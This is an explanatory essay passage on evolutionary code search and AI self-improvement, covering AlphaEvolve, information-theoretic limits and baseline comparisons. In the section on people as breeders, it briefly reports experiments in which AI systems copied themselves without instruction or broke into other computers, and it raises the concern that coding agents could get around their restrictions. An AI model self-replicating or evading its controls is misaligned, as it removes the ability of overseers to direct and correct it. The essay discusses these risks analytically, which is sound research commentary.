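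Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve can test candidates in stages. If the full test takes 100 hours and a one-hour test eliminates nine candidates out of ten, testing a thousand candidates takes 11,000 hours instead of 100,000. A language model can also grade properties that are hard to capture in code, such as simplicity, though Novikov and colleagues haven't optimized the system for evaluation by language models.

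AlphaEvolve's archive, called the program database, selects programs by combining MAP-Elites, which Lehman and colleagues also used, with "islands", separate populations that can develop in different directions. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results on the one they cared about. They suspect that programs that do well on different measures have different structures, which gives the models more varied examples to work from.

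In tests on matrix multiplication, removing the evolving instructions, the background material or the larger model made the results worse, as did letting only one function evolve. Results were also worse when every proposal started from the original program, a first sign that selection adds something beyond simple sampling.

### What it found in mathematics

The best-known result concerns multiplying two 4×4 matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice gives $7 \times 7 = 49$ for the 4×4 case. Methods of this type write the product $C$ of matrices $A$ and $B$ as

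$$C = \sum_{k=1}^{R} W_k \,\langle U_k, A\rangle\,\langle V_k, B\rangle,$$

where $U_k$, $V_k$ and $W_k$ are fixed matrices of coefficients, and $\langle U_k, A\rangle$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $A$. Each term takes one multiplication between a number from $A$ and a number from $B$, so the aim is to make $R$ as small as possible.

AlphaEvolve searched for a program that finds such coefficients. It started from a standard method that adjusts them gradually to reduce the error. Over 15 successive changes, it rewrote the optimizer, the starting values and the error measure, and added random noise and a penalty for coefficients far from integers or half-integers. The evaluator ran each program from several random starting points and scored it by the smallest $R$ it reached and how often it reached that value. It also rounded the coefficients before checking them, because a nearly correct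 formula doesn't multiply matrices exactly.

The result was a formula with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues describe it as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years. AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system built specifically for this problem, had reached 47, but only in binary arithmetic.

The claim covers only methods of the form above. According to a footnote in the paper, methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they don't have this form, so they can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. The saving grows with repeated use. One application saves 2% of the multiplications, while a 4,096×4,096 matrix takes six levels of 4×4 blocks and saves $1 - (48/49)^6$, or about 12%. That count ignores additions and the time spent moving data, so a real program would not necessarily run 12% faster.

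The search also lowered the best known number of multiplications for 13 other matrix sizes. For example, it found a way to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×6 one with 90 multiplications instead of 93. For some sizes, it did better when the researchers put their own ideas into the starting program.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It typically evolved programs that searched for better constructions, each starting from the best one so far and running for a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds. Early programs made large gains from poor starting points, and later ones specialized in fine adjustments.

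The improvements varied in size. In a hexagon-packing problem, the edge of the outer hexagon shrank from 4.000 to 3.942, or 1.5%. In Erdős's minimum overlap problem, an upper bound fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924, about five parts in a million. In 11 dimensions, the search found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, one more than the previous record. Even the small improvements are real, because they set new records and anyone can check the constructions.

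However, people did much of the work by choosing the problems and deciding how to score solutions. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to formulate them. Google DeepMind could then set up most experiments in hours.

### What it improved at Google

Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, can leave a machine with plenty of free memory but no free processor capacity, or the reverse. Google calls the leftover resources "stranded". AlphaEvolve evolved a rule that ranks the machines able to take a given job. If the job would use a fraction $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction $m$ of its free memory, the machine's score is

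$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right).$$

A machine scores −3 if the job would take half of its processor capacity and half of its memory, and −5.25 if the job would take 80% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory. Borg therefore chooses the first, which won't be left with unusable memory. The evaluator was a simulator based on past workloads, and Google tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not seen. After deployment, the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. This is strong evidence of a better product, since the gain held up on unseen workloads and in actual use.

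The rule can't do much damage, since Borg considers only machines that can run the job. Google preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers could read it. Both choices limited what the search could do and made the result safer to deploy.

Other gains were harder to value. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, but the standard design tools independently found the same improvement at a later stage. It also made FlashAttention, heavily optimized code for running language models, 32% faster in one configuration. The evaluator compared outputs on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input.

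### Why a 23% faster kernel saved 1%

The result closest to self-improvement concerns a kernel, a small program that runs repeatedly on specialized chips. This kernel multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, the model family that AlphaEvolve uses. The chips split a large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrix shapes and the hardware. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule for choosing the tile size. The researchers collected matrix shapes from real use, used half in the search and kept the other half for testing.

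The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the one experts had designed, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. These two figures reveal how much of the training time the kernel took. If it runs 1.23 times as fast, it needs $1/1.23$, or 81.3%, of its former time. Let $f$ be its original share of training time. Then

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.01, \qquad f = \frac{0.01}{0.187} \approx 0.053.$$

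The kernel therefore took about 5% of training time, though the share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, because any saving between 0.5% and 1.5% would round to 1%.

This also limits the possible gain, since even a kernel that took no time at all would have cut training time by only about 5%. A second speedup of the same size would save less than the first, about 0.8%, because the kernel now takes up a smaller share of the total. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, applies to any search that improves one part of a larger process, so a large local speedup may save little time overall.

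A 1% saving is still valuable when training is expensive. The search also took days. Novikov and colleagues report that engineers had needed several months for the same work, while Google DeepMind's announcement says weeks. But a faster kernel produces the same model sooner. It makes AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements only if someone uses the saved time or computing power to train a better model, which then writes better proposals. Novikov and colleagues call these gains "moderate" and say the feedback takes months.

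Small gains could add up if people applied the search to many parts of the process. If each improvement cut the remaining training time by 1%, 69 of them would halve it. Novikov and colleagues expect the early successes to encourage people to build more evaluators, which would lead to more discoveries. This is plausible, but progress would then depend on how quickly people can find important problems with measurable solutions, and they will probably find the easiest savings first.

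A second reply is that an evaluator can test something much broader than a kernel. People also built the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding benchmark, but a gain on it can feed back into the search in a way a better tile size can't. The limit on gains therefore depends less on whether people built the evaluator than on how much of the skill of self-improvement it measures.

### What customers still have to supply

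AlphaEvolve's general release on 9 July 2026 kept this division of labour. As Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, customers need a starting program, with the parts that can be changed marked, and a deterministic script that tests and scores candidates. They run the script themselves, send the scores back to Google's service and decide whether to deploy the result.

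Building a good evaluator can require considerable knowledge of the business. Coolblue, an online retailer, used AlphaEvolve to improve its 28-day demand forecasts. The score combined accuracy over the first seven days and over the full period, with a strict penalty for predicting too little demand, because the company wanted to avoid running out of stock. A different penalty would have led the search to favour different forecasts. After 200 iterations, the forecast error was more than 5% lower.

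Klarna, a payments company, reports that AlphaEvolve doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after trying nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. FM Logistic reports a 10.4% improvement in warehouse routes that it had already optimized heavily. Google says AlphaEvolve cut the extra disk writes in its Spanner database by 20% and found quantum circuits with a tenth of the previous error rate. The range of uses is impressive, but these are success stories from a product announcement, and they don't show how often the method fails or what a simpler method would have achieved.

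An engineering director at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, says that AlphaEvolve lets the company routinely test optimizations that once took too long to explore. The company's engineers still control the benchmark, review the changes and decide whether to release them.

### People as breeders

In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two ways in which AI systems could evolve. Human-built evaluators fit the "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criterion of success and control reproduction, as farmers do when they choose which cattle to breed. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment, and whatever copies itself most successfully spreads.

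AlphaEvolve fits the first description well. The user's evaluator sets the criterion, the database's rules determine which programs have descendants, and the marked blocks limit what can vary. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives the agents more freedom, but its benchmark and archive rules play the same roles. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that the paper discusses both systems as steps towards self-improving agents, and that such efforts remain largely in closed test environments under human oversight.

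"Bounded" gains can still be large. Human control over selection influences the direction of change but doesn't make the change small, as breeding showed by producing very different dogs from the same wild ancestors. The low ceiling on the kernel's benefit came instead from the kernel being a small part of training.

In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that selection alone needn't make AI systems selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He and Simon Friederich had earlier compared AI development to domestication, in which breeders can select for docility. They argued that even ruthless commercial competition might not favour selfish systems as long as people choose which ones reproduce. They acknowledged that systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave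 danger.

Müller and colleagues think that breeding AI is less safe than breeding cattle. Selecting cows for milk yield does not make them better at escaping from the farm, but developers mostly select AI systems for cognitive ability. This may erode human control, according to a caption in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The argument is stronger when the thing evolving is a coding agent, which might find ways around its restrictions as it becomes more capable, than when it is a circle packing, which has no effect on human control.

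The second concern in *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) is that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. If a system fails badly once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 independent tests will miss the failure about 90% of the time. An evaluator can therefore be good enough to produce steady gains but too weak to show that the result is safe.

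The boundary between breeding and an ecosystem may also shift. According to The Brighter Side of News, the April paper held that known agents couldn't fully replicate themselves. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or broke into other computers to do so. They don't attribute this copying to evolution, but argue that it could allow a shift to uncontrolled selection. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but want measurable criteria for when a system has become evolvable enough to need special controls. They propose assessing the whole agent system as well as the model, since a frozen model can be part of a system that evolves.

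## The case that an ingredient is missing

Cautious observers expect better evaluators to extend what these systems can do. Sceptics think the loop lacks something that neither a better evaluator nor a longer search would supply, though they disagree among themselves about what is missing.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence because they can't plan or predict the consequences of their actions (Unsupervised Learning podcast, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, 2026). Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the belief that scale alone will produce general intelligence, argues that neural networks need symbolic techniques alongside them (Antithesis, *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*). Both are talking about general intelligence, and their points apply only partly to evolutionary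 search over code. The search doesn't need the model to predict what an edit will do, because an evaluator runs the edited program and scores the result. The search is also partly symbolic already, since it works on programs that an interpreter executes.

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) discuss self-improvement directly and identify the missing ingredient as "symbolic model synthesis", which means building explicit mechanisms, such as programs or equations, and testing them against something other than the model's own output. They define it by function, so a neural network that did this would count. They also think the developers of the newest models have begun to add it, so their position is milder than the title suggests.

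### A frozen model proposes only what it finds likely

Selection can only choose among programs the model writes. If the model writes the program you need with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in $N$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^N$. When $p$ is one in a billion, a search of 10,000 attempts succeeds about once in 100,000 runs. A frozen model's weights don't change after a near miss, so sceptics conclude that the search mostly brings out what the model could already do.

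*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested this for automatically optimized scaffolds. The researchers ran the original and the optimized scaffold many times on each test task and counted the tasks each solved at least once. If optimization only makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already solve sometimes, the optimized scaffold's lead should shrink as both scaffolds get more attempts.

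On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges from case descriptions, the optimized scaffold led the original by 25 points on a single attempt and by 3 points after 64 attempts. The original solved 53 of the 100 tasks at least once. The optimized scaffold solved 56, including seven that the original never solved, but it failed four that the original had solved. About 21 of the 25 points came from tasks that both could solve.

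The result was different for a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out* in HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents. The original scaffold used its second search query to restate the question, and in 128 runs it never found the entry on George Litto, which contained the missing evidence. The optimized scaffold searched for the name it had just found. It reached the entry in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122. The model was the same, so its chance of producing the right answer depends on what the scaffold shows it. But this is one question, and across the hard HotpotQA questions, the share solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 70.7% to at most 73.2%.

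I think the better reply to the sceptics is that an evolutionary search doesn't have to find everything in one attempt.

Suppose a program needs five changes, and the model proposes each of them in 1% of attempts. All five together would appear about once in ten billion attempts. If each change raises the score by itself, the search can keep it and look for the next, finding all five in about 500 attempts. This requires the intermediate programs to score well enough to be kept. If the score rises only once all five changes are made, the odds are again one in ten billion.

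### A closed loop adds no information

The mathematical basis for this argument is the data-processing inequality. Let $X$ be some fact about the world, $Y$ a model, and $Z$ anything computed from the model's own output. Since $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$,

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. A model that rereads, rewrites or trains on its own output can't learn anything about $X$ that it didn't already contain.

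Zenil and colleagues derive a similar result for imitation. If a new model $R$ trains on samples from an old model $Q$, its expected loss is

$$H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, R).$$

The first term, the entropy of $Q$, is fixed. The second measures how much $R$ differs from $Q$, and it is zero only when they are identical. Perfect training therefore makes $R$ a copy of $Q$, and if training is imperfect, nothing in the objective makes the resulting difference an improvement.

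In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested R-Zero, a nearly closed loop in which a model writes questions, answers them and treats its most frequent answer as correct. Over 15 rounds, accuracy on held-out problems peaked in round 4 and later declined. Their measure of new content in the generated text had already reached zero in round 3.

Search over code is different because the evaluator is outside the model. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) calls a loop closed only if it gets no fresh human data, no feedback from an environment and no signal from a fixed, independent verifier. A program that checks circle packings is such a verifier. Zenil and colleagues accept this exception and give the example of code whose measured running time on a trusted benchmark decides which version survives.

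In mathematics, the objection fails for another reason. The statement of the circle-packing problem already determines the best possible score, so strictly speaking there is no information left to add, only computation to do. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a single 1 hidden among $n$ positions. After checking $b$ of them, a searcher has on average learned

$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

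bits about where it is. Checking 512 of 1,024 positions yields 5.5 of the 10 bits. The data contained all ten from the start, but finding them takes work.

### How much information an evaluator supplies

Choosing the best of $N$ candidates singles out one of $N$ possibilities, so the choice conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits. For 64 candidates, that is 6 bits. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove the general statement. If $V$ is the evaluator, $C$ the set of candidates and $K$ the number of the chosen one, then

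$$I(V; C_K \mid C) \le H(K \mid C) \le \log_2 N.$$

A search that picks the best of 64 candidates in each of 80 rounds gets at most 480 bits of information from those choices, or about 60 characters of plain text. Each additional bit per round requires twice as many candidates. If candidate quality is normally distributed, the best of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Picking from 4,096 candidates, 64 times as many, doubles the bits per round and raises that average to about 3.6 standard deviations.

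A few bits of information can still produce a large gain. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the same model 16 times on arithmetic problems, with rewards assigned by coin toss. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 18.0% on average, but the best run reached 80.0%. Picking that run conveys at most 4 bits and gains 62 points over the average. The bound limits how much a choice can reveal about the evaluator, but it doesn't limit how much better the chosen candidate is. The choice can only help, though, if a good candidate is already among the options.

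*DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026) separated the two ways a search like AlphaEvolve's uses scores. One version put the best earlier programs in the prompt but hid their scores from the model. Another showed the scores but picked the programs at random.

| Task | Standard search | Scores hidden | Programs picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box optimization | 2.642 | 2.578 | 1.429 |
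| Hexagon packing | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.786 |
| Efficient convolution | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.550 |

Hiding the scores made little difference, but selecting programs at random gave much worse results. The model apparently benefits from seeing good programs, even without their scores.

Written feedback has far more room for information. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates the limit for a text of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, drawn from a vocabulary of 150,000. Each token can carry up to $\log_2 150{,}000$, or 17.2, bits. The same calculation gives limits for other kinds of feedback:

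| What the search receives | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| The choice of the best of 64 candidates | 6 bits |
| The number of tasks solved out of 60 | 5.9 bits |
| Pass or fail on each of 60 tasks | 60 bits |
| A log of 1,024 tokens | About 17,600 bits |
| Logs of 10 million tokens | About 172 million bits |

The limits for text are very generous, since most of a log is predictable and much of the rest is irrelevant, so we need experiments to find out whether the extra information helps. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Meta-Harness* with a coding agent that searches for better scaffolds. A single evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of diagnostic material. On text classification, the median scaffold reached 34.6% accuracy when the agent saw only earlier code and scores. Adding summaries written by a language model raised this to 34.9%, whereas access to the full execution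 logs raised it to 50.0%. The summaries apparently left out the useful details.

The information that enters this way can be very specific. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined scaffolds evolved for ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, and found that they contained recipes for particular tasks and lists of where objects tend to be. For one very small model, the winning scaffold was a controller that never called the language model. Such information is new in the sense the argument requires, but most of it would be useless outside the simulator.

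A related complaint is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its attempts, gives the model little information. In *bits per sample*, Dwarkesh Patel points out that a model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, replies that this information is valuable because it concerns exactly the result that matters. It concedes that the information is enough only when the model can already almost do the task.

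### People choose the problem and the measure of success

A search that gets plenty of information from its evaluator still depends on whoever decided what to evaluate. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, provided an example in March 2026 with a system called autoresearch. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that an AI agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 ways to improve the training of a small language model. Together, these changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. But Karpathy had written the instructions, and the agent worked with one file, one metric and a fixed time limit for each experiment. It was also improving a much smaller model than the one it ran on.

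Sceptics think the choices made before the run are the real research. Karpathy, who is not a sceptic, expects every leading AI company to use such loops, with people "(optionally)" contributing at the edges, and regards the remaining difficulties as "just engineering".

One reply is to let the search make more of these choices. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) proposes an outer loop that can rewrite an inner loop's scoring function and stopping rule. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), the search looks for reward functions, the formulas that tell a learning system what to aim for. But it scores each reward function by how well the resulting system performs, and someone still has to define good performance. If the search chooses one measure, another is always needed to judge that choice.

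This doesn't show that anything is missing from the models. Even the Gödel machine starts with a measure of success that its builders wrote, and a system can get much better at reaching a goal that was set from outside. How much credit people deserve for a particular result is a separate question, which experiments that change only the formulation of a problem can help answer.

### Research needs judgment that no quick test can score

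Karpathy's optimism is conditional on the metric being "reasonably efficient to evaluate" or having a faster substitute, such as results from a smaller network. Many research decisions don't meet that condition. No quick test can show whether a question deserves a year of work or whether a strange measurement is a discovery. Zenil and colleagues argue that in open-ended science, the researcher has to help build the tests, so the evaluator needs to improve along with the system.

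Self-improvement also involves decisions of this kind. Testing one new archive rule for the Darwin Gödel Machine requires running an entire search. If each search took as long and cost as much as the original run, trying 80 rules once each, one after another, would take about three years and $1.76 million. LeCun's objection is stronger here than for edits that are quick and cheap to test, because when a test takes weeks, an agent needs some ability to predict which ideas are worth testing.

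Testing on fewer tasks helps to some extent. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026), the search tested its first ten candidates on all 300 tasks and later ones on only 60. This was enough to keep the candidates improving, whereas they improved little without feedback. But smaller tests don't help with questions for which nobody has a test.

The obvious substitute is a language model's opinion. But if the same model makes the proposals and judges them, the loop is closed and the information argument applies again. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* describes a case in which a model's critiques looked plausible at every step while quality collapsed over the run. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and concludes that current self-improvement "consistently saturates". But its evidence on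 self-correction comes from 2023 and 2024 papers about models revising their own answers, so it is weak evidence about current agents that run and test code.

A more promising answer is to use the model's judgment to choose which ideas to test, and the test results to decide which ones work. The loop stays open because the results still come from the real world. Suppose that one idea in 20 works, and that a model approves 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. About one in six of the approved ideas will then work, so a laboratory needs roughly six expensive tests per success instead of 20. The model's judgment is far from reliable in this example, but it still reduces the number of tests per success by more than two thirds.

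### What a stronger model would change

The information argument is the only one whose conclusion is that self-improvement is impossible. It applies to models of any strength, but only in loops without an outside check. It therefore doesn't rule out evolutionary search over code, though it is good reason for concern when a system starts to grade itself.

The argument from likely proposals concerns speed and range. A language model gives every next token some probability, so no program is strictly out of reach unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely tokens. A stronger model weakens the argument because it makes more programs likely and can take larger steps, but every frozen model still has programs it would practically never write. Getting it to write them may require changing its weights.

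The argument about human choices would apply almost as well to a stronger model, because it concerns who sets the goal. People could let current models choose more of their own problems, or refuse to let much better models do so. Human control over the goal limits how independent the process is, but not how large the gains can be.

The argument from judgment would still partly hold. A better model would waste fewer experiments, but it couldn't make a year-long experiment finish sooner. This suggests that progress will be fast where a program can be scored in minutes and much slower in deciding what is worth studying.

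## Does evolutionary search beat repeated sampling?

An evaluator that scores a program in minutes also makes repeated sampling possible. This much simpler method gives the model the same prompt a thousand times, scores every answer and keeps the best, with no archive, parents or generations. If it does as well as evolutionary search for the same money, then evolution adds little, and the results so far come mostly from the model and the evaluator.

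### When steps help

Evolution can save attempts by keeping each useful change as soon as it raises the score, as in the earlier example of a program that needed five changes. If idea $i$ appears in a proposal with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, the expected numbers of attempts are

$$N_{\text{at once}} = \prod_i \frac{1}{p_i}, \qquad N_{\text{in steps}} = \sum_i \frac{1}{p_i}.$$

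The table shows how much the saving depends on the score rising at every step and on the ideas being independent. It assumes a program that combines three ideas, each of which turns up in one proposal in a thousand, except in the last row:

| Case | Attempts at once | Attempts in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Each idea raises the score by itself | 1 billion | 3,000 |
| The first idea raises the score, but the other two only help together | 1 billion | 1,001,000 |
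| The score rises only when all three are present | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| The first idea is rare, but a model that has it adds each of the others half the time | 4,000 | 1,004 |

The last row may be closest to how a strong model behaves, since a model that finds the right algorithm can often write the rest of the program too. The saving is then only fourfold, and it can easily be lost. Each evolutionary attempt takes more compute because the prompt contains earlier programs, and the search also uses some attempts on parents that don't lead to a solution.

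Evolutionary search should therefore beat repeated sampling when a solution has several parts that each raise the score but that the model rarely produces together. Experiments are needed to show whether real problems are like this, but until 2026 few developers of evolutionary systems had compared them with repeated sampling at the same budget.

### ShinkaEvolve and two simple baselines

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. The main evolutionary system it tests is ShinkaEvolve, Sakana AI's open-source counterpart to AlphaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve samples parents from several separate populations, rejects proposals that are too similar to earlier ones, and learns during the run which of several language models to use. It has tens of settings. Risi works at Sakana AI, and one of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped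 with the runs, so careless use of the system is unlikely to have skewed the comparison.

Gideoni and colleagues tested two baselines, each of which fits in a single Python file:

- **Independent sampling** sends the model the same prompt every time and keeps the best program. It has no settings of its own.
- **Sequential sampling** generates 20 programs, then picks three at random from those that ran without errors. It adds these three and their scores to the prompt and generates 20 more. After ten rounds, it starts again from nothing.

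Neither baseline favours high-scoring programs when choosing what to include in the prompt. Sequential sampling does build on earlier programs, though, and its prompt includes their scores.

The test compared the methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ends before AlphaEvolve's results came out, and the same prompt, which contained very little mathematical advice. ShinkaEvolve ran for 500 to 800 generations on that budget. The table also gives AlphaEvolve's results and the records that stood before it.

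| Problem | Better | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.510 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
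| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance, 16 points | lower | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

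Independent sampling did somewhat worse than ShinkaEvolve, winning on two of the nine problems, tying on two and losing on five. Sequential sampling did about as well as ShinkaEvolve, with four wins, two ties and three losses. The baselines were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can generate many programs at once.

The two baselines differ only in that sequential sampling can build on earlier programs. It did better than independent sampling on four problems and worse on two. The gap was larger in a test on ten Kaggle data-science competitions, where each method had 24 hours per competition and was compared with AIDE, a search system designed for such competitions. Sequential sampling beat AIDE on six of the ten, while independent sampling beat it on only two. So earlier programs can be useful even when the search does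 not select them by score.

This doesn't fit well with the experiment by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, in which picking programs at random made an AlphaEvolve-like search much worse. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, and sequential sampling restarts regularly, so a bad line of programs can't last long. It remains unclear when selecting programs by score is worthwhile.

On ALE-Bench, a set of difficult optimization problems from programming contests, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten problems. But each method generated only 50 programs per problem, which left ShinkaEvolve little time to benefit from its archive. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve's strictly sequential search may also commit it to poor directions early.

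### Small budgets and single runs

ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each mathematical problem because the whole comparison already cost more than $70 per problem. The closer results could therefore be due to chance.

The budget is a larger concern. On four of the nine problems, none of the three $20 methods reached the record that stood before AlphaEvolve, whereas AlphaEvolve beat the earlier record on all nine. The gap is clearest for the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size. AlphaEvolve reached 593, while both baselines stopped at 438 and ShinkaEvolve at 402. Models often try to build the arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and probably much larger, and people gave it more mathematical knowledge, so its lead can't be credited to its evolutionary method alone. Still, similar results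 at $20 are poor evidence that the methods would perform equally well at other budgets.

Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets. They cite a 2026 study by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs of open mathematical statements, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each. This is encouraging for simple methods, but stepwise search needs partial credit, and a proof checker usually gives less of it than a packing score does.

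Comparing methods at a single budget can also give a misleading ranking. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared three evolutionary strategies on five common tasks, varying the number of separate runs and the number of iterations per run. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one run was the best with 40. On another, the best number of iterations was far below the usual choice, so more separate runs would have been a better use of the budget. Running a search 40 times and keeping the best result is itself repeated sampling, so the two methods can be combined.

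The comparison also depends on how the budget is measured. One evolutionary proposal may use far more tokens than one independent sample, because the model has to read earlier programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues for counting tokens instead of proposals. It also reran the candidate programs, which eliminated a claimed fivefold gain and, with it, the ranking of methods on that task. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) finds that most differences between capable models disappear when compute is the measure. A stronger model can make better proposals, but each one uses more compute, so a model that needs less compute per proposal may do about as well by making more attempts.

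### Changing the problem

Sceptics credit much of evolutionary search's success to the people who set up the problem. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by reformulating the uncertainty inequality while keeping the search methods and the $20 budget the same.

The problem concerns even functions $f$ and their Fourier transforms $\hat f$, where neither is positive at zero. Let $A(f)$ be the smallest radius beyond which $f$ is never negative. Mathematicians want the largest constant $C$ for which

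$$A(f)\,A(\hat f) \ge C$$

holds for every such function. Any valid function therefore gives an upper bound on $C$, and the search tries to lower that bound. AlphaEvolve considered only functions of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{n=0}^{3} \alpha_n H_{4n}\!\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x\right) e^{-\pi x^2},$$

where the $H_{4n}$ are Hermite polynomials, a standard family. These functions equal their own Fourier transforms, so the bound is simply $A(f)^2$. The condition $f(0) = 0$ fixes one coefficient and leaves three to choose.

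The new formulation allowed terms up to $n = 7$ and rescaled the polynomials so that their large leading coefficients would no longer cause numerical errors. Every method had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 with the old formulation, and both baselines and ShinkaEvolve reached 0.3482 with the new one. The second improvement is roughly 20 times as large as the first, and it came from a change people made to the evaluator, which none of the search methods could edit.

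Gideoni and colleagues also made problems more restrictive, which had the opposite effect. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods found packings whose radii summed to 2.514, well below the usual 2.636. All three also reached the same value, 0.3824, on a restricted version of Erdős's problem. The formulation limits how good a result can be, and on these problems even simple methods reach that limit.

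However, tuning three or seven coefficients is a small task, and an ordinary numerical optimizer inside the evolved program can do most of the tuning. Such problems can hardly distinguish a good search method from a mediocre one. The experiment also didn't test whether a model could find the better formulation itself.

Advice in the prompt is another human contribution. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing suggests using circles of different sizes, placing them carefully at corners and edges, and trying specific optimization routines. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with the minimal prompt. Six runs are very few, and even if the prompts were equally good, four successes would split this way about one time in five.

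The expert prompt didn't help the baselines. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to prevent mistakes their own system tended to make. If so, comparing systems that each use their own prompt partly measures how much work went into the prompts.

### What a search does with its attempts

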